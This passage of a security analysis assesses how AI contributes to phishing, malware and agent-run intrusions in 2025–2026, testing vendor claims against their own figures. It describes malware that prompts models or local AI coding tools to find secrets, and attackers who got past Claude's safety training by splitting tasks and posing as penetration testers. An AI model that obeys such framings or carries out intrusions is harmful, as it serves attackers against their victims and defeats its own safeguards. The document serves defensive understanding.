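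Microsoft also says that Tycoon2FA, at its peak, accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft was blocking each month. That figure must refer to a narrower group than the phishing threats counted in Microsoft's quarterly reviews, perhaps the attempts that a particular product or stage of filtering caught. The reviews count between 2.4 and 2.9 billion phishing threats a month, while Tycoon2FA generated tens of millions of emails. Even 90 million would be less than 4% of the total.

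In early March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and several companies seized 330 Tycoon2FA domains. Microsoft reports that emails linked to the service fell to 1.2 million in June, 92% below the monthly average of 15.1 million for the second half of 2025. Part of that decline came before the seizure. The monthly percentage changes that Microsoft published imply about 8.7 million emails in February, so the fall from February to June was about 86%.

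The operators looked for new hosting and registered many new domains under Russia's country code, but they hadn't regained their earlier scale by the end of June. No single competitor replaced them, but the wider market survived. In October, Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) described a Chinese-language network of phishing-kit operators and a marketplace that sold tools and infrastructure for large-scale phishing. Microsoft helped police forces and other partners disrupt that too.

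The Tycoon2FA case suggests that seizing shared infrastructure can reduce phishing even when AI makes phishing emails easy to write, because an email is of little use to attackers if its link no longer works.

### Using the account, or only the name

Once inside an account, an attacker can read the owner's email, copy files and write to colleagues from a genuine address. A person would need days to search 50,000 stolen messages for unpaid invoices, but an AI model can sort them quickly and pick out the large payments. Microsoft reports that attackers now use AI to sort stolen data.

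Attackers can also impersonate someone without stealing an account. Microsoft defines business email compromise as an attacker pretending to be a trusted person or organisation to persuade an employee to make a fraudulent payment or send sensitive documents. Despite the word "compromise", the email can come from an unrelated address that displays the chief executive's name.

Microsoft counted about 10.7 million of these attacks in the first quarter of 2026. Its monthly figures for the second quarter add up to about 16 million, but nearly 9 million of those came in April, when a few very large campaigns pushed up the total. The figures for May (3.4 million) and June (3.9 million) were close to the first quarter's monthly average, so the increase did not last.

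Microsoft reports that in the second quarter, 87–92% of first messages in these attacks were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?", and only 3–8% asked for a particular payment or document. Attackers don't need a language model to write such openers. A model would be more useful once the employee replies, because the attacker then has to answer questions, stay in character and explain why the payment is urgent. It could also hold thousands of these conversations at once, while a person can hold only a few. Microsoft's figures here cover only first messages, so they don't show whether attackers are using models this way.

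On 1 June, one attacker used ordinary automation to send messages to more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours, or about 400 people a minute. Some messages appeared to come from sales executives and asked for lists of customers' unpaid bills. Others used the chief executive's name and asked staff to send salary payments to a new bank account.

A script inserted the names and sent the messages through a commercial bulk-email service. The emails went to shared mailboxes, such as payroll, so the attacker didn't have to research individual employees. An invisible image in each email showed which recipients had opened it and were worth pursuing. The emails passed standard checks on the sending domain and contained no malicious link or attachment for a filter to find. Microsoft doesn't mention AI in its description of the campaign.

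Later campaigns were larger. The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) covers Microsoft's account of a CEO fraud involving a million emails. It also describes attackers who used messages about passkeys as lures, took over cloud accounts and stole data. Attackers can evidently use a security improvement as a pretext when staff expect messages about it.

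### ClickFix and voice phishing

ClickFix attacks trick victims into running a malicious command themselves. A web page tells visitors to fix an error or prove that they are human by copying some text, pasting it into a system window and pressing a key. The command typically installs malware. The attacker doesn't need a software flaw, and email filters have no malicious attachment to inspect. Microsoft had already reported widespread use of the technique in the 2025 edition of the report.

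AI can translate the instructions and make the page more convincing. But the trick needs only a few sentences, and the same ones work on every visitor, so AI probably helps attackers less here than with a message about the recipient's job.

In voice phishing, the attacker calls the victim by phone or over the internet, often pretending to be from the victim's IT help desk. Microsoft (2026), announcing new protections for its workplace chat and calling service, Teams, gives the example of a caller who mentions an "account issue" after suspicious email activity. The attacker can create that activity by "email bombing", or flooding the victim's inbox with unwanted messages, and then call to offer help. Microsoft's *Help on the line* (2026) describes a real compromise that began with a support call on Teams.

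Voice phishing through Teams grew faster than any other threat in Microsoft's review of the second quarter. By the end of June, weekly attempts had risen about 80% since the start of 2026 and were nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. These figures imply that attempts grew more than fivefold in the second half of 2025. But Microsoft's chart shows a peak of only around 10,000 malicious calls a week, while the company detected more than 500 million phishing emails a week.

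Call attempts have probably risen more than actual conversations. Microsoft says a growing share of the calls go unanswered, end quickly or are rejected, partly because of its own new protections.

Microsoft says that attackers use AI to improve false voices and deepfakes. In the best-known version of this fraud, a cloned voice impersonates the boss, but impersonation of executives was largely absent from attacks over Teams. Most callers there claimed to be technical support. Few employees at a large firm know what everyone on the help desk sounds like, so an attacker can make that call with any believable voice.

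AI could matter more in voice phishing by replacing the human caller. A person can talk to only one victim at a time, and software that holds the whole conversation would remove that limit. Microsoft's count of calls doesn't separate human callers from synthetic ones, so we can't tell from it how much of the growth comes from AI.

### What falling email volume means

Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion email phishing threats in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.6 billion in the second, a drop of 8%. We might expect a rise instead if AI lets criminals send far more phishing. The table gives monthly figures, with those marked "about" calculated from the percentage changes that Microsoft published.

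| Detected emails | January 2026 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All phishing | 2.9 billion | 2.6 billion | 2.4 billion |
| With a QR code | 7.6 million | 18.7 million | 8.3 million |
| Leading to a page behind a CAPTCHA | about 5.8 million | 11.9 million | 2.2 million |
| Business email compromise | about 3.5 million | about 4.1 million | 3.9 million |
| Linked to Tycoon2FA | about 6.0 million | about 7.4 million | 1.2 million |

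The Tycoon2FA disruption explains little of the overall decline. Total monthly volume fell by about 500 million emails between January and June. Even the service's average output in late 2025, 15.1 million emails a month, equals only 3% of that drop. The disruption matters far more for the categories in which Tycoon2FA was prominent, such as pages behind a CAPTCHA.

The fall is evidence against the simplest version of the claim about scale, that AI keeps increasing the volume of phishing email. Sending email already cost so little that AI could not make it much cheaper. Microsoft screens 5.2 billion emails a day, so the phishing it detected in the second quarter was about 1.6% of the email it screened.

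Fewer but better emails could still do more harm. At the click rates in the 2024 experiment, about 222 tailored emails would produce the same 120 clicks as 1,000 generic ones, so an attacker could send 78% fewer emails without losing clicks. Microsoft makes a similar argument in its April post, attributing the higher click rate to precision rather than greater volume. Coker also reported that the combined share of phishing and social engineering in Microsoft's incident data rose from 22% to 30%, which would fit with more successful messages.

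The totals also include only emails that Microsoft detected. If AI makes some lures good enough to pass the filters, detected phishing could fall while successful phishing rises. Attackers may also have moved some effort to Teams and other channels, although the recorded calls are far too few to account for a drop of hundreds of millions of emails.

The decline may not have lasted. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), a review of the third quarter, reports a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of September. Phishing behind CAPTCHAs recovered, while phishing with QR codes kept falling. Neither the rise in total volume nor the earlier fall is strong evidence about AI's influence, because a few large campaigns or a new phishing rental service can change these numbers within weeks. Better evidence would come from comparing how often AI-written and human-written lures that reached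 real inboxes led to stolen accounts.

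## Malware written or steered by AI

Attackers who get in through a phishing email or an unpatched server usually still need malware to do things like collect passwords or lock files. Microsoft says attackers use AI to generate "custom malware", which can mean several things. A person may write malware with a model's help and then run it without the model. A model may produce many altered copies of one program so that security software doesn't recognise them. Some malware contacts a model while running on the victim's machine and acts on the reply.

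### A model as programming assistant

According to Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), people usually decide what the malware should do and where to use it, and use a model to speed up the programming by fixing errors, adapting code to new environments or rewriting it in another programming language. For example, a criminal whose password stealer works only on Windows could get help writing a Mac version without first becoming an expert on Macs.

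Microsoft's main example is Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that used AI coding tools to write, refine and rebuild parts of its malware. The group also used AI agents to create fake company websites, set up servers and test its malware. It generated some of its code with models it had "jailbroken", or manipulated into bypassing their safety rules.

The security company Huntress found AI-written code in a break-in on 3 June 2026. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports that the intruder logged in with stolen credentials and ran the AI-written script, which listed the users, computers and groups in the victim's Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts. The intruder then copied data out with legitimate cloud tools. The rest of the attack was familiar, and the stolen credentials probably mattered more than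 the script, since free programs could already do the same job.

The attacker still has to get into the target's systems, choose what to steal, run the servers that control the malware and notice when the model's code is wrong. Careless use of a model can also expose the attacker's operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-backed group that asked Google's model Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

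AI-written code often has a recognisable style. Microsoft found green check marks and red crosses in Coral Sleet's code, along with chatty comments about what the program would do "for now". Other warning signs it lists are needlessly elaborate structure and long names that restate the obvious. The script that Huntress recovered still had a placeholder where the server's name belonged. The script's title, "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", suggests that earlier versions had failed.

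### Many versions of one program

Antivirus software recognises known malware partly by signatures, patterns that analysts have found in earlier copies. Attackers have long used tools that scramble or compress a program to change those patterns. An AI model can go further by restructuring the code and writing each function differently, so that two copies share little text. Microsoft's April post calls this "payload regeneration".

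Rewriting the code doesn't change what the malware has to do. A program that steals browser passwords must still read them from where the browser stores them and send them to the attacker. Security software that watches for such behaviour can catch a new version of the malware. SC Media's account of the Huntress case recommends this approach, because a script used only once has no known signature. The attacker also has to check that each new version works, since a model can introduce errors when it rewrites code.

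Attackers also confuse analysts by burying the malicious part in harmless code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two examples from Russia-linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times for no useful reason. CANFAIL contains comments pointing out which blocks of code the program doesn't use. The AI model probably wrote these comments to explain the filler it had produced, and the attackers left them in.

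Microsoft's daily count of blocked malware files has barely risen, which is weak evidence that AI has not made it much easier to flood defenders with new variants. It is weak because attackers could already make variants easily and the count excludes any that evaded detection.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Malware of this kind contains a request in ordinary language, such as one for commands that gather information about the computer. It sends the request to a model over the internet and runs the commands or code it receives in reply.

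The attacker can hide the commands from a scanner that inspects the file, because the file contains the request to the model but not the model's reply. The reply can also vary from one run to the next, and a more elaborate program can send the model a description of the victim's machine and request commands suited to it.

But the malware now depends on an internet connection and someone's account with an AI service. The provider can close the account, and the model may refuse the request or return commands that don't work. Defenders also have new signs to look for, such as the text of the request, the access key for the AI service, and connections to that service from a program that has no reason to use it. In March 2026, Microsoft called attackers' efforts in this area "experimental and uneven" and cited problems with reliability, delays and operational risk.

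Google's researchers have published the most detailed record of malware written or steered by AI. Their 2025 tracker separates malware "observed in operations" from experiments, and the 2026 editions add more cases.

| Malware | What the model does | Real attack or prototype |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system information | Real attacks on Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches the victim's machine for secrets, through AI tools already there | Real attacks |
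| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Prototype |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that search, copy and encrypt files | Prototype |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that downloads and runs more malware | Probably a prototype |
| PROMPTSPY | Reads an Android phone's screen and chooses where to tap or swipe | Unclear; Google describes no victims |

PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's computer emergency team calls LAMEHUG, is the clearest case of a state using such malware. Google identified its use by the Russian state-backed group APT28 in June 2025 and said it was the first malware it had seen query a language model in live operations. The program posed as an image generator while it obtained commands from Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, probably with stolen access keys. The attackers could have written the same commands into the program, so the model added concealment and flexibility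 but no new ability.

One version of PROMPTFLUX was designed to have Gemini rewrite its entire code every hour. In samples that Google examined, however, its author had switched off the update function, and the malware could not compromise a device or network. Assured (2025) quotes Google's John Hultquist on the whole group of discoveries: "While most of this is experimental, it's a step forward from hypothetical."

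HONESTCUE shows why AI companies can't rely on models to refuse such requests. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), the malware prompts Gemini for a small program that downloads a file and runs it. Ordinary installers do this too, so the request looks harmless on its own. HONESTCUE then runs the resulting code in memory without saving it to disk, where a scanner might find it. A single account uploaded all the samples to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files, so Google suspects that one person or a small group was still testing the idea.

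Later designs give the model more control. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini returns the next action and where on the screen to perform it. This lets the malware navigate menus that its author never saw. CLOSEDQUORUM, which Cisco's security research group Talos described in September 2026, queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that it can continue if one of the four is unavailable. This makes it harder for a single AI company to disable the malware by closing an account. Finding a sample doesn't by itself show that anyone has used it in an attack.

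*Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) covers CAIRN, a free framework that Talos built for finding malware that uses AI.

### The s1ngularity attack

In the best-documented real case, the attacker didn't need to supply an AI model. Nx is a popular tool for building and testing software, which developers download from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. In August 2025, an attacker stole the credential for publishing Nx and used it to release versions containing malware. Kurmi (2025) reports in *s1ngularity* that the first appeared on 26 August and that the malicious versions stayed available for just over five hours.

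The malware collected passwords and access keys from developers' machines and published them in new public repositories (online project folders) on the victims' own GitHub accounts. Many of these repositories had "s1ngularity" in their names. The malware also checked for command-line AI tools, which let a developer type requests to a model that can read files and run commands. If it found Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, it prompted the tool to search the machine for files that might contain secrets. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools. Google's description of QUIETVAULT closely matches this malware, so the two are probably the same.

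With this method, the attacker didn't have to pay for a model or hide an access key in the malware. The attacker also didn't have to list every file worth stealing, because the model could pick out promising ones by their names and locations.

Microsoft's cheat sheet states that the malware leaked "about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files across 225 victims". This wording combines figures for different groups of people. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by a cloud security company that collected much of the leaked data, gives them separately:

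| What leaked in the first phase | Amount | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets, by all methods | over 2,000 | over 1,700 |
| Files, in Wiz's sample | over 20,000 | 225 |
| Valid secrets inside those files | under 100 | not stated |

The 225 people are therefore only those in Wiz's sample whose files leaked. The malware took most of the 2,000 secrets using ordinary code that looked in known places, not through the AI search.

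Wiz found that the AI search succeeded in fewer than a quarter of cases. Only about half of the victims had one of the tools installed, and some of those tools weren't set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini's default settings, which confine it to the current project's folder, stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attacker changed the instructions between versions, but one change led to refusals because it described the task as "penetration testing", a legitimate security check.

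The conventional part of the attack did far more damage. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub access keys still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories. Attackers used such keys to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, and Wiz found thousands more valid credentials in those repositories. Cancelling the leaked keys faster would have prevented much of this damage, whether or not AI had helped to find them.

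Wiz's figures reflect the models and default settings of August 2025. A future attack could find more if it used a more capable model with access to the whole machine. An organisation can reduce the danger by limiting which files its developers' AI tools may read.

### What researchers have counted

Nobody in this literature has timed a group of malware developers with and without AI. Microsoft bases its claim that AI speeds up their work on what it has observed of attackers, especially Coral Sleet's rapid growth in capability. The claim is very plausible, since the same models help ordinary programmers with the same tasks, but Microsoft doesn't say whether a job that took a week now takes a day or an hour.

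Researchers often infer AI's involvement from the style of the code, such as emojis and excessive comments, but style can mislead them. An attacker can hide the model's role by deleting the emojis and comments in seconds. A person can also write tidy code with too many comments, or copy an AI-written section from a harmless project. Counts based on style are likely to miss the more careful attackers.

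Records of what attackers typed are better evidence. Google can examine how suspicious accounts use Gemini, and Talos has collected logs from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini on attackers' own machines. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses these logs. They are direct proof that attackers use AI, but they cover only the attackers whose machines Talos could observe.

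Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples with some connection to AI in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026). Only 12 (3%) had appeared on the customer computers that the company monitors. The rest existed only on VirusTotal or in sandboxes, which are isolated systems for testing suspicious files. Most were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions. Some samples merely used the name of an AI product to fool victims.

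McBroom concludes that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes", and that existing defences catch AI-written malware in the same way as other malware. The company reports that it blocked every sample it saw trying to reach a customer.

The 3% is the share of known AI-linked malware samples that reached one company's customers, not AI's share of all malware. For comparison, Microsoft blocks about 405 new malware files every seven seconds. To measure AI's share, researchers would need to take a random sample of all new malware and determine how each file was written, which they can't do reliably from the style of the code.

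The count also can't support the headline of Kovacs (2026), *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. Unit 42's figures don't measure development time, and a claim about success rates would need a matching figure for malware written without AI, because many conventional samples on VirusTotal may never reach a victim either.

Other claims suggest wider use. Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026) reports that experts at the security company Kaspersky say language models are generating "substantial portions of malicious software". The phrase could mean large parts of individual programs or a large share of all malware.

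Attackers' use of AI may also have changed since August. In February 2026, Google's researchers had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experimental AI malware. By 16 November, the latest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was reporting that attackers increasingly use autonomous systems of several AI agents. Such agents can run ordinary hacking tools, so a count of malware samples could miss them entirely.

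## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

An intrusion counts as AI-orchestrated if an AI agent chooses and carries out most of the steps, with or without human direction. Microsoft divides the development of such intrusions into three stages: the espionage campaign of September to November 2025, the laboratory attacks of April to June 2026, and the real-world autonomous attacks that began in July.

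### How an agent conducts an intrusion

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to a program that runs the commands the model writes and sends back the output. The agent then repeats a loop:

1. Observe: the model receives its goal and a record of what the agent has found so far.
2. Plan: the model picks the next thing to try.
3. Act: the program runs the command, for example a scan of the network.
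4. Read: the model goes through the output and picks out what matters.
5. Correct: if the attempt failed, the model looks for a reason and changes the plan.

Suppose an agent controls an employee's laptop and is trying to reach the payroll server. It finds the server on the network and a password in an old maintenance script, but the server rejects the password. A conventional attack program would stop there unless its author had planned for this failure. The agent may instead try the password on the backup server, which the script also mentions, and look for a way from there to payroll.

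A long intrusion produces more output than one model can usefully handle at once, so larger systems divide the work. One such system is ARTEX, an open-source framework that several groups of attackers used in autumn 2026. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), which draws on research by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a main agent that directs planners and workers. The planners and workers share a record of facts, findings and goals, so if one worker finds a password, another can try it somewhere else.

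In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Much of that was probably the same record, which the models had to reread at each step.

### Why the time between steps matters

Individual commands already ran quickly, so an agent saves time mainly between them, when a person would read the output and decide what to do next.

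For example, an intrusion might require 60 commands that each run for 20 seconds, or 20 minutes in total. A person who needs five minutes to read, decide and type before each command would take 5 hours and 20 minutes. An agent that needs ten seconds before each command would take half an hour.

In general, the total time is n × (r + d), where n is the number of steps, r is how long each command runs and d is the time spent deciding on each step. An agent mainly reduces d. It can also reduce n if it chooses better steps, or increase n if it keeps trying things that don't work.

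Human attackers also stop work at the end of the day. If the attacker in the example starts at three in the afternoon and stops at six, the job runs into a second day. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft's point that agents "can work around the clock, on weekends, and on holidays" and try several ways in at once. Some of the fall "from days to minutes" may therefore come from agents working through nights and weekends.

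An AI agent can do little to speed up data transfer over a network connection. Copying a terabyte at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, whether a person or an agent starts the transfer. Coker reports that Microsoft lists exfiltration among the tasks AI has cut to minutes. This claim is most plausible when the attacker wants a small amount of data and finding it used to take most of the time.

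The best public figures on the speed of AI agents' attacks come from the CrowdStrike research. According to Trent, the agents in one campaign issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person manages around 40. However, the agents were working on several victims at once, so their speed advantage against any single victim was probably well below 37-fold.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the first campaign in Microsoft's sequence in mid-September 2025 and published its account in November, which probably explains the dates Microsoft gives. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

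The attackers got around Claude's safety training by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They also told Claude it worked for a legitimate security company and was testing defences. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. People chose the targets and built the system that ran Claude. They also approved the move from scouting to active exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to reach more systems, and the final choice of data to take.

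The percentage measures how much of the hands-on work the AI did, so it is weak evidence of who was in control. Someone who makes only five decisions can still choose whom to attack and what to steal. But Microsoft's description of AI at this stage as something that "assists" in orchestrating a campaign seems understated for a case where the model did most of the work.

Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret it had uncovered. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

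An agent's loop catches some of these errors much better than others. An invented password fails as soon as the agent tries it. A worthless document that the model has labelled "secret" produces no error message, so the mistake may go unnoticed until a person reads it.

Anthropic could see the attackers' requests to Claude and Claude's replies, so its account is strong evidence of how the work was divided between Claude and the human attackers. It had a less direct view of the victims' networks, and therefore of how much damage the successful break-ins did.

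### Complete attacks in the laboratory

Without human help, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on an emulated enterprise, a group of machines set up to resemble a company's network. Microsoft notes that nobody was defending it.

Microsoft also cites a similar result from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose test simulates a complete attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 was the second model to solve it, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Microsoft may be describing the same simulation twice, since two models had solved each and GPT-5.5 was one of them both times. If so, the evidence for this stage includes one successful test instead of two.

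An agent is much less likely to finish a long chain of steps than to complete any one of them. The table shows how often an agent would finish 32 steps if every try at every step had the same chance of success. The success rates per try are invented.

| Chance of success per try | Finishes with one try per step | Finishes with up to two tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
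| 99% | 72% | over 99% |

An agent that succeeds at each step nine times out of ten would almost never complete a long intrusion if it couldn't notice a failure and try again. With a second try at each failed step, it would finish most of the time.

This is also why the absence of defenders matters so much. A failed attempt in the laboratory delays the agent by a few seconds. In a real company, it may lock an account or alert an analyst who disconnects the machine, and then the agent can't try again. The tests show that models can plan and carry out all the stages of an attack in sequence, but they are much weaker evidence about attacks on organisations that are watching for intruders.

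Microsoft's digest of the report doesn't state how often the two models succeeded. Even a low success rate could be useful to a criminal with many possible victims. An agent that completes 19% of its attacks has an 88% chance of at least one success against ten similar companies, if the outcomes are independent. A spy targeting one particular ministry would care much more about the success rate against a single target and whether a failed attempt would expose the operation.

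### How long open-weight models lag behind

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor how customers use their models and close the accounts of those who abuse them, as Anthropic did in the espionage case. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind closed models at orchestrating attacks.

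If that lag holds, open-weight models should match the April to June 2026 laboratory results between November 2026 and January 2027. An average lag can't precisely predict when they will match a particular test result, but it suggests that restrictions on the best closed models give defenders months rather than years.

Attackers can already use models that can't carry out a whole attack alone. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an October campaign that used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, and another company's commercial model. A person gave the agents instructions as they worked. A model that can't complete 32 steps by itself may manage ten at a time if a person helps whenever it gets stuck.

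### ARTEX and the ConnectWise attack

Microsoft dates the start of real-world autonomous attacks to July 2026, the month of the JadePuffer extortion case. ARTEX, an AI attack tool, appeared on GitHub the same month. The user sets a goal and connects any AI model, and the tool's agents try to carry out the whole attack, from studying the target to copying out its data. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, said he designed it for research and authorised security testing.

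On 8 October, after attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, the developer announced that he would stop updating ARTEX and make it closed source. He denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. Greig reports that other developers had already made copies and that at least one Chinese company now sells access to a version.

Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, had been using ARTEX since at least September. The group has been active since 2021 and usually steals data. Microsoft described its best-known operation in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). The operation was a supply-chain attack, which reaches many organisations through a supplier they all trust. The supplier was ConnectWise, which sells software for managing companies' IT systems.

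The group first used a much cruder method, trying unsuccessfully to guess the passwords of 327 Microsoft accounts at eight organisations over four days ending on 14 October. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute.

The attack averaged about 26 attempts a minute over the four days, which is slower than these figures suggest. Greig reports that nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, in which the service temporarily stops accepting sign-ins to an account after too many failures. Only about 3,000 of the 151,000 attempts can have received any other response.

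An agent that adapted to these results should have changed its approach long before the end. Perhaps the agents adapted poorly, or perhaps they had started a conventional password-guessing program and left it running. Either way, an old and simple defence made most of their speed useless.

The next day the group turned to ConnectWise, where it didn't have to guess. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service copies customers' data from Microsoft 365, so customers had already given it extensive access. An application like this signs in through a service principal, an account that belongs to the application instead of a person. It proves its identity with a stored secret or certificate, since a program can't approve a prompt on a phone. The attack then went roughly as follows:

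1. The attackers used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to sign in to customers' tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in Microsoft's cloud. To Microsoft's systems, they looked like the backup application.
2. In some tenants, the agents went on to explore the directory, which lists an organisation's users, groups and applications.
3. The agents changed the credentials of applications, which could let the attackers return later.
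4. They also made changes involving identities, groups and privileged roles.

Microsoft counted more than 2,250 tenants that Storm-0940 reached in this way. It hasn't said how many the group compromised, Kapko reports, and a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean that the attackers saw or stole data. According to Greig, Microsoft said that most of the targeting failed but that the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after it first targeted an organisation.

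ConnectWise shut down several services on Saturday 17 October, two days after the group turned to it, and began restoring them the following Wednesday. This response was quick by the standards of many companies, but too slow to help an organisation that had lost control of an administrator account within three hours.

It is harder to say how much of this speed came from AI. Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 reached the tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute", but this is also the peak rate it gave for the failed password guessing. The match could be a coincidence, but more likely the report applies one measurement to both parts of the campaign.

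A short conventional script with working credentials could sign in to 2,250 tenants within minutes, so the stolen access explains most of the reach. An agent would be more useful after signing in, when it has to work out what to do with each tenant's different applications, users and permissions. The three-hour figure covers that work, so it is better evidence of AI's contribution than the number of sign-ins.

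Microsoft says that AI agents carried out these steps for the attackers. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, Huntress partly checked this account against its own telemetry. It found the two consistent and described the attack as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". So people were probably still directing the campaign, and some of what looked like AI activity may have been ordinary automation.

### The search for exposed secrets

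In the second ARTEX campaign that Microsoft described, attackers looked for application credentials that developers had published by mistake, so they didn't need to break into a supplier. A developer may put an application's secret into a program while testing it, forget to remove it, and upload the program to a public GitHub repository.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for secrets belonging to OAuth applications. OAuth is a standard that lets an application access data without the owner's password. Anyone who has the application's secret can sign in as the application and do whatever it is allowed to do.

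From 28 October, Microsoft saw a single internet address use valid application credentials to sign in to other organisations' tenants. Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that in one case the attackers stole more credentials, used the victim's AI services, and copied data from its cloud storage and from its key vaults, where organisations keep passwords and encryption keys. The security company Todyl described related activity from the same address a day before Microsoft published its findings.

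Criminals and security companies have used ordinary programs to search GitHub for secrets for years. These programs can recognise text that looks like a key and test whether it works, but they usually produce a long list. Someone then has to find out whose key each one is, what it opens and whether there is anything worth taking. An agent can do this for every working key, including thousands that a person wouldn't bother to investigate.

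This raises the risk for small organisations in particular. A forgotten key to a minor company's test system might once have gone unused because nobody had time to look at it. If an attacker can check it with almost no effort, its obscurity offers little protection. Microsoft hasn't shown how many victims fit this description, but the economics resemble those of personalised phishing, where AI also makes less valuable targets worth attacking.

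Both campaigns depended on credentials that already worked. The backup application's broad access and the keys in public code were unrelated to AI, and human attackers had used such weaknesses before. This fits the view of Microsoft's red team that AI mainly makes existing attack paths easier to exploit.

### Whether such attacks are still rare

Microsoft claimed in October 2026 that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity was still low and that people still directed most complex intrusions. Events since then have cast much more doubt on the first claim than on the second.

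CrowdStrike reports that a China-linked group it calls VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days starting on 17 October. Trent lists foreign ministries, think tanks, telecommunications providers and American companies in fields such as semiconductors, defence and medicine as targets. He treats the campaign as separate from Storm-0940's.

The number of successful break-ins is much less clear. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that activity after the initial break-in was confirmed at nine organisations, or less than 5% of those targeted. Trent also cites comments to the press that about 70% of the targets, which would be about 140 organisations, showed evidence of intrusion, either confirmed or assessed with moderate confidence. The higher figure must use a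 much looser standard of evidence, so nine is the safer minimum, though the true number could be considerably larger.

CrowdStrike's researchers could read some of the agents' transcripts because the attackers had intermittently left a control server exposed. The transcripts contain instructions in Chinese, marked as coming from a human. At decision points, the operator gave the agents instructions such as to create a way back into a server or to extract administrators' passwords.

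At a pharmaceutical company, the operator asked the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software, and the agents did the tedious work of checking them. Unlike the laboratory tests, this intrusion involved defenders, and the operator used knowledge of those defenders to help the agents avoid them.

The table compares this campaign with two of the others. "Targeted" includes organisations where the attackers failed.

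| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known successes | Evidence of human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | About 30 | A small number | People chose targets and approved the main steps |
| Storm-0940, September–October 2026 | Hundreds | "Many", with no published total | Huntress's data fit an operator steering the tools |
| VAPOR PANDA, October 2026 | Over 200 | At least nine | Written instructions in the agents' transcripts |

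The human role looks fairly similar in 2025 and 2026. In both of the best-documented cases, people set the goals and stepped in at important moments, and agents did most of the work in between. But the number of organisations that such a campaign could target grew. "Meaningful human direction" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because if one person can direct dozens of intrusions, a shortage of skilled attackers limits the number of attacks less than it did.

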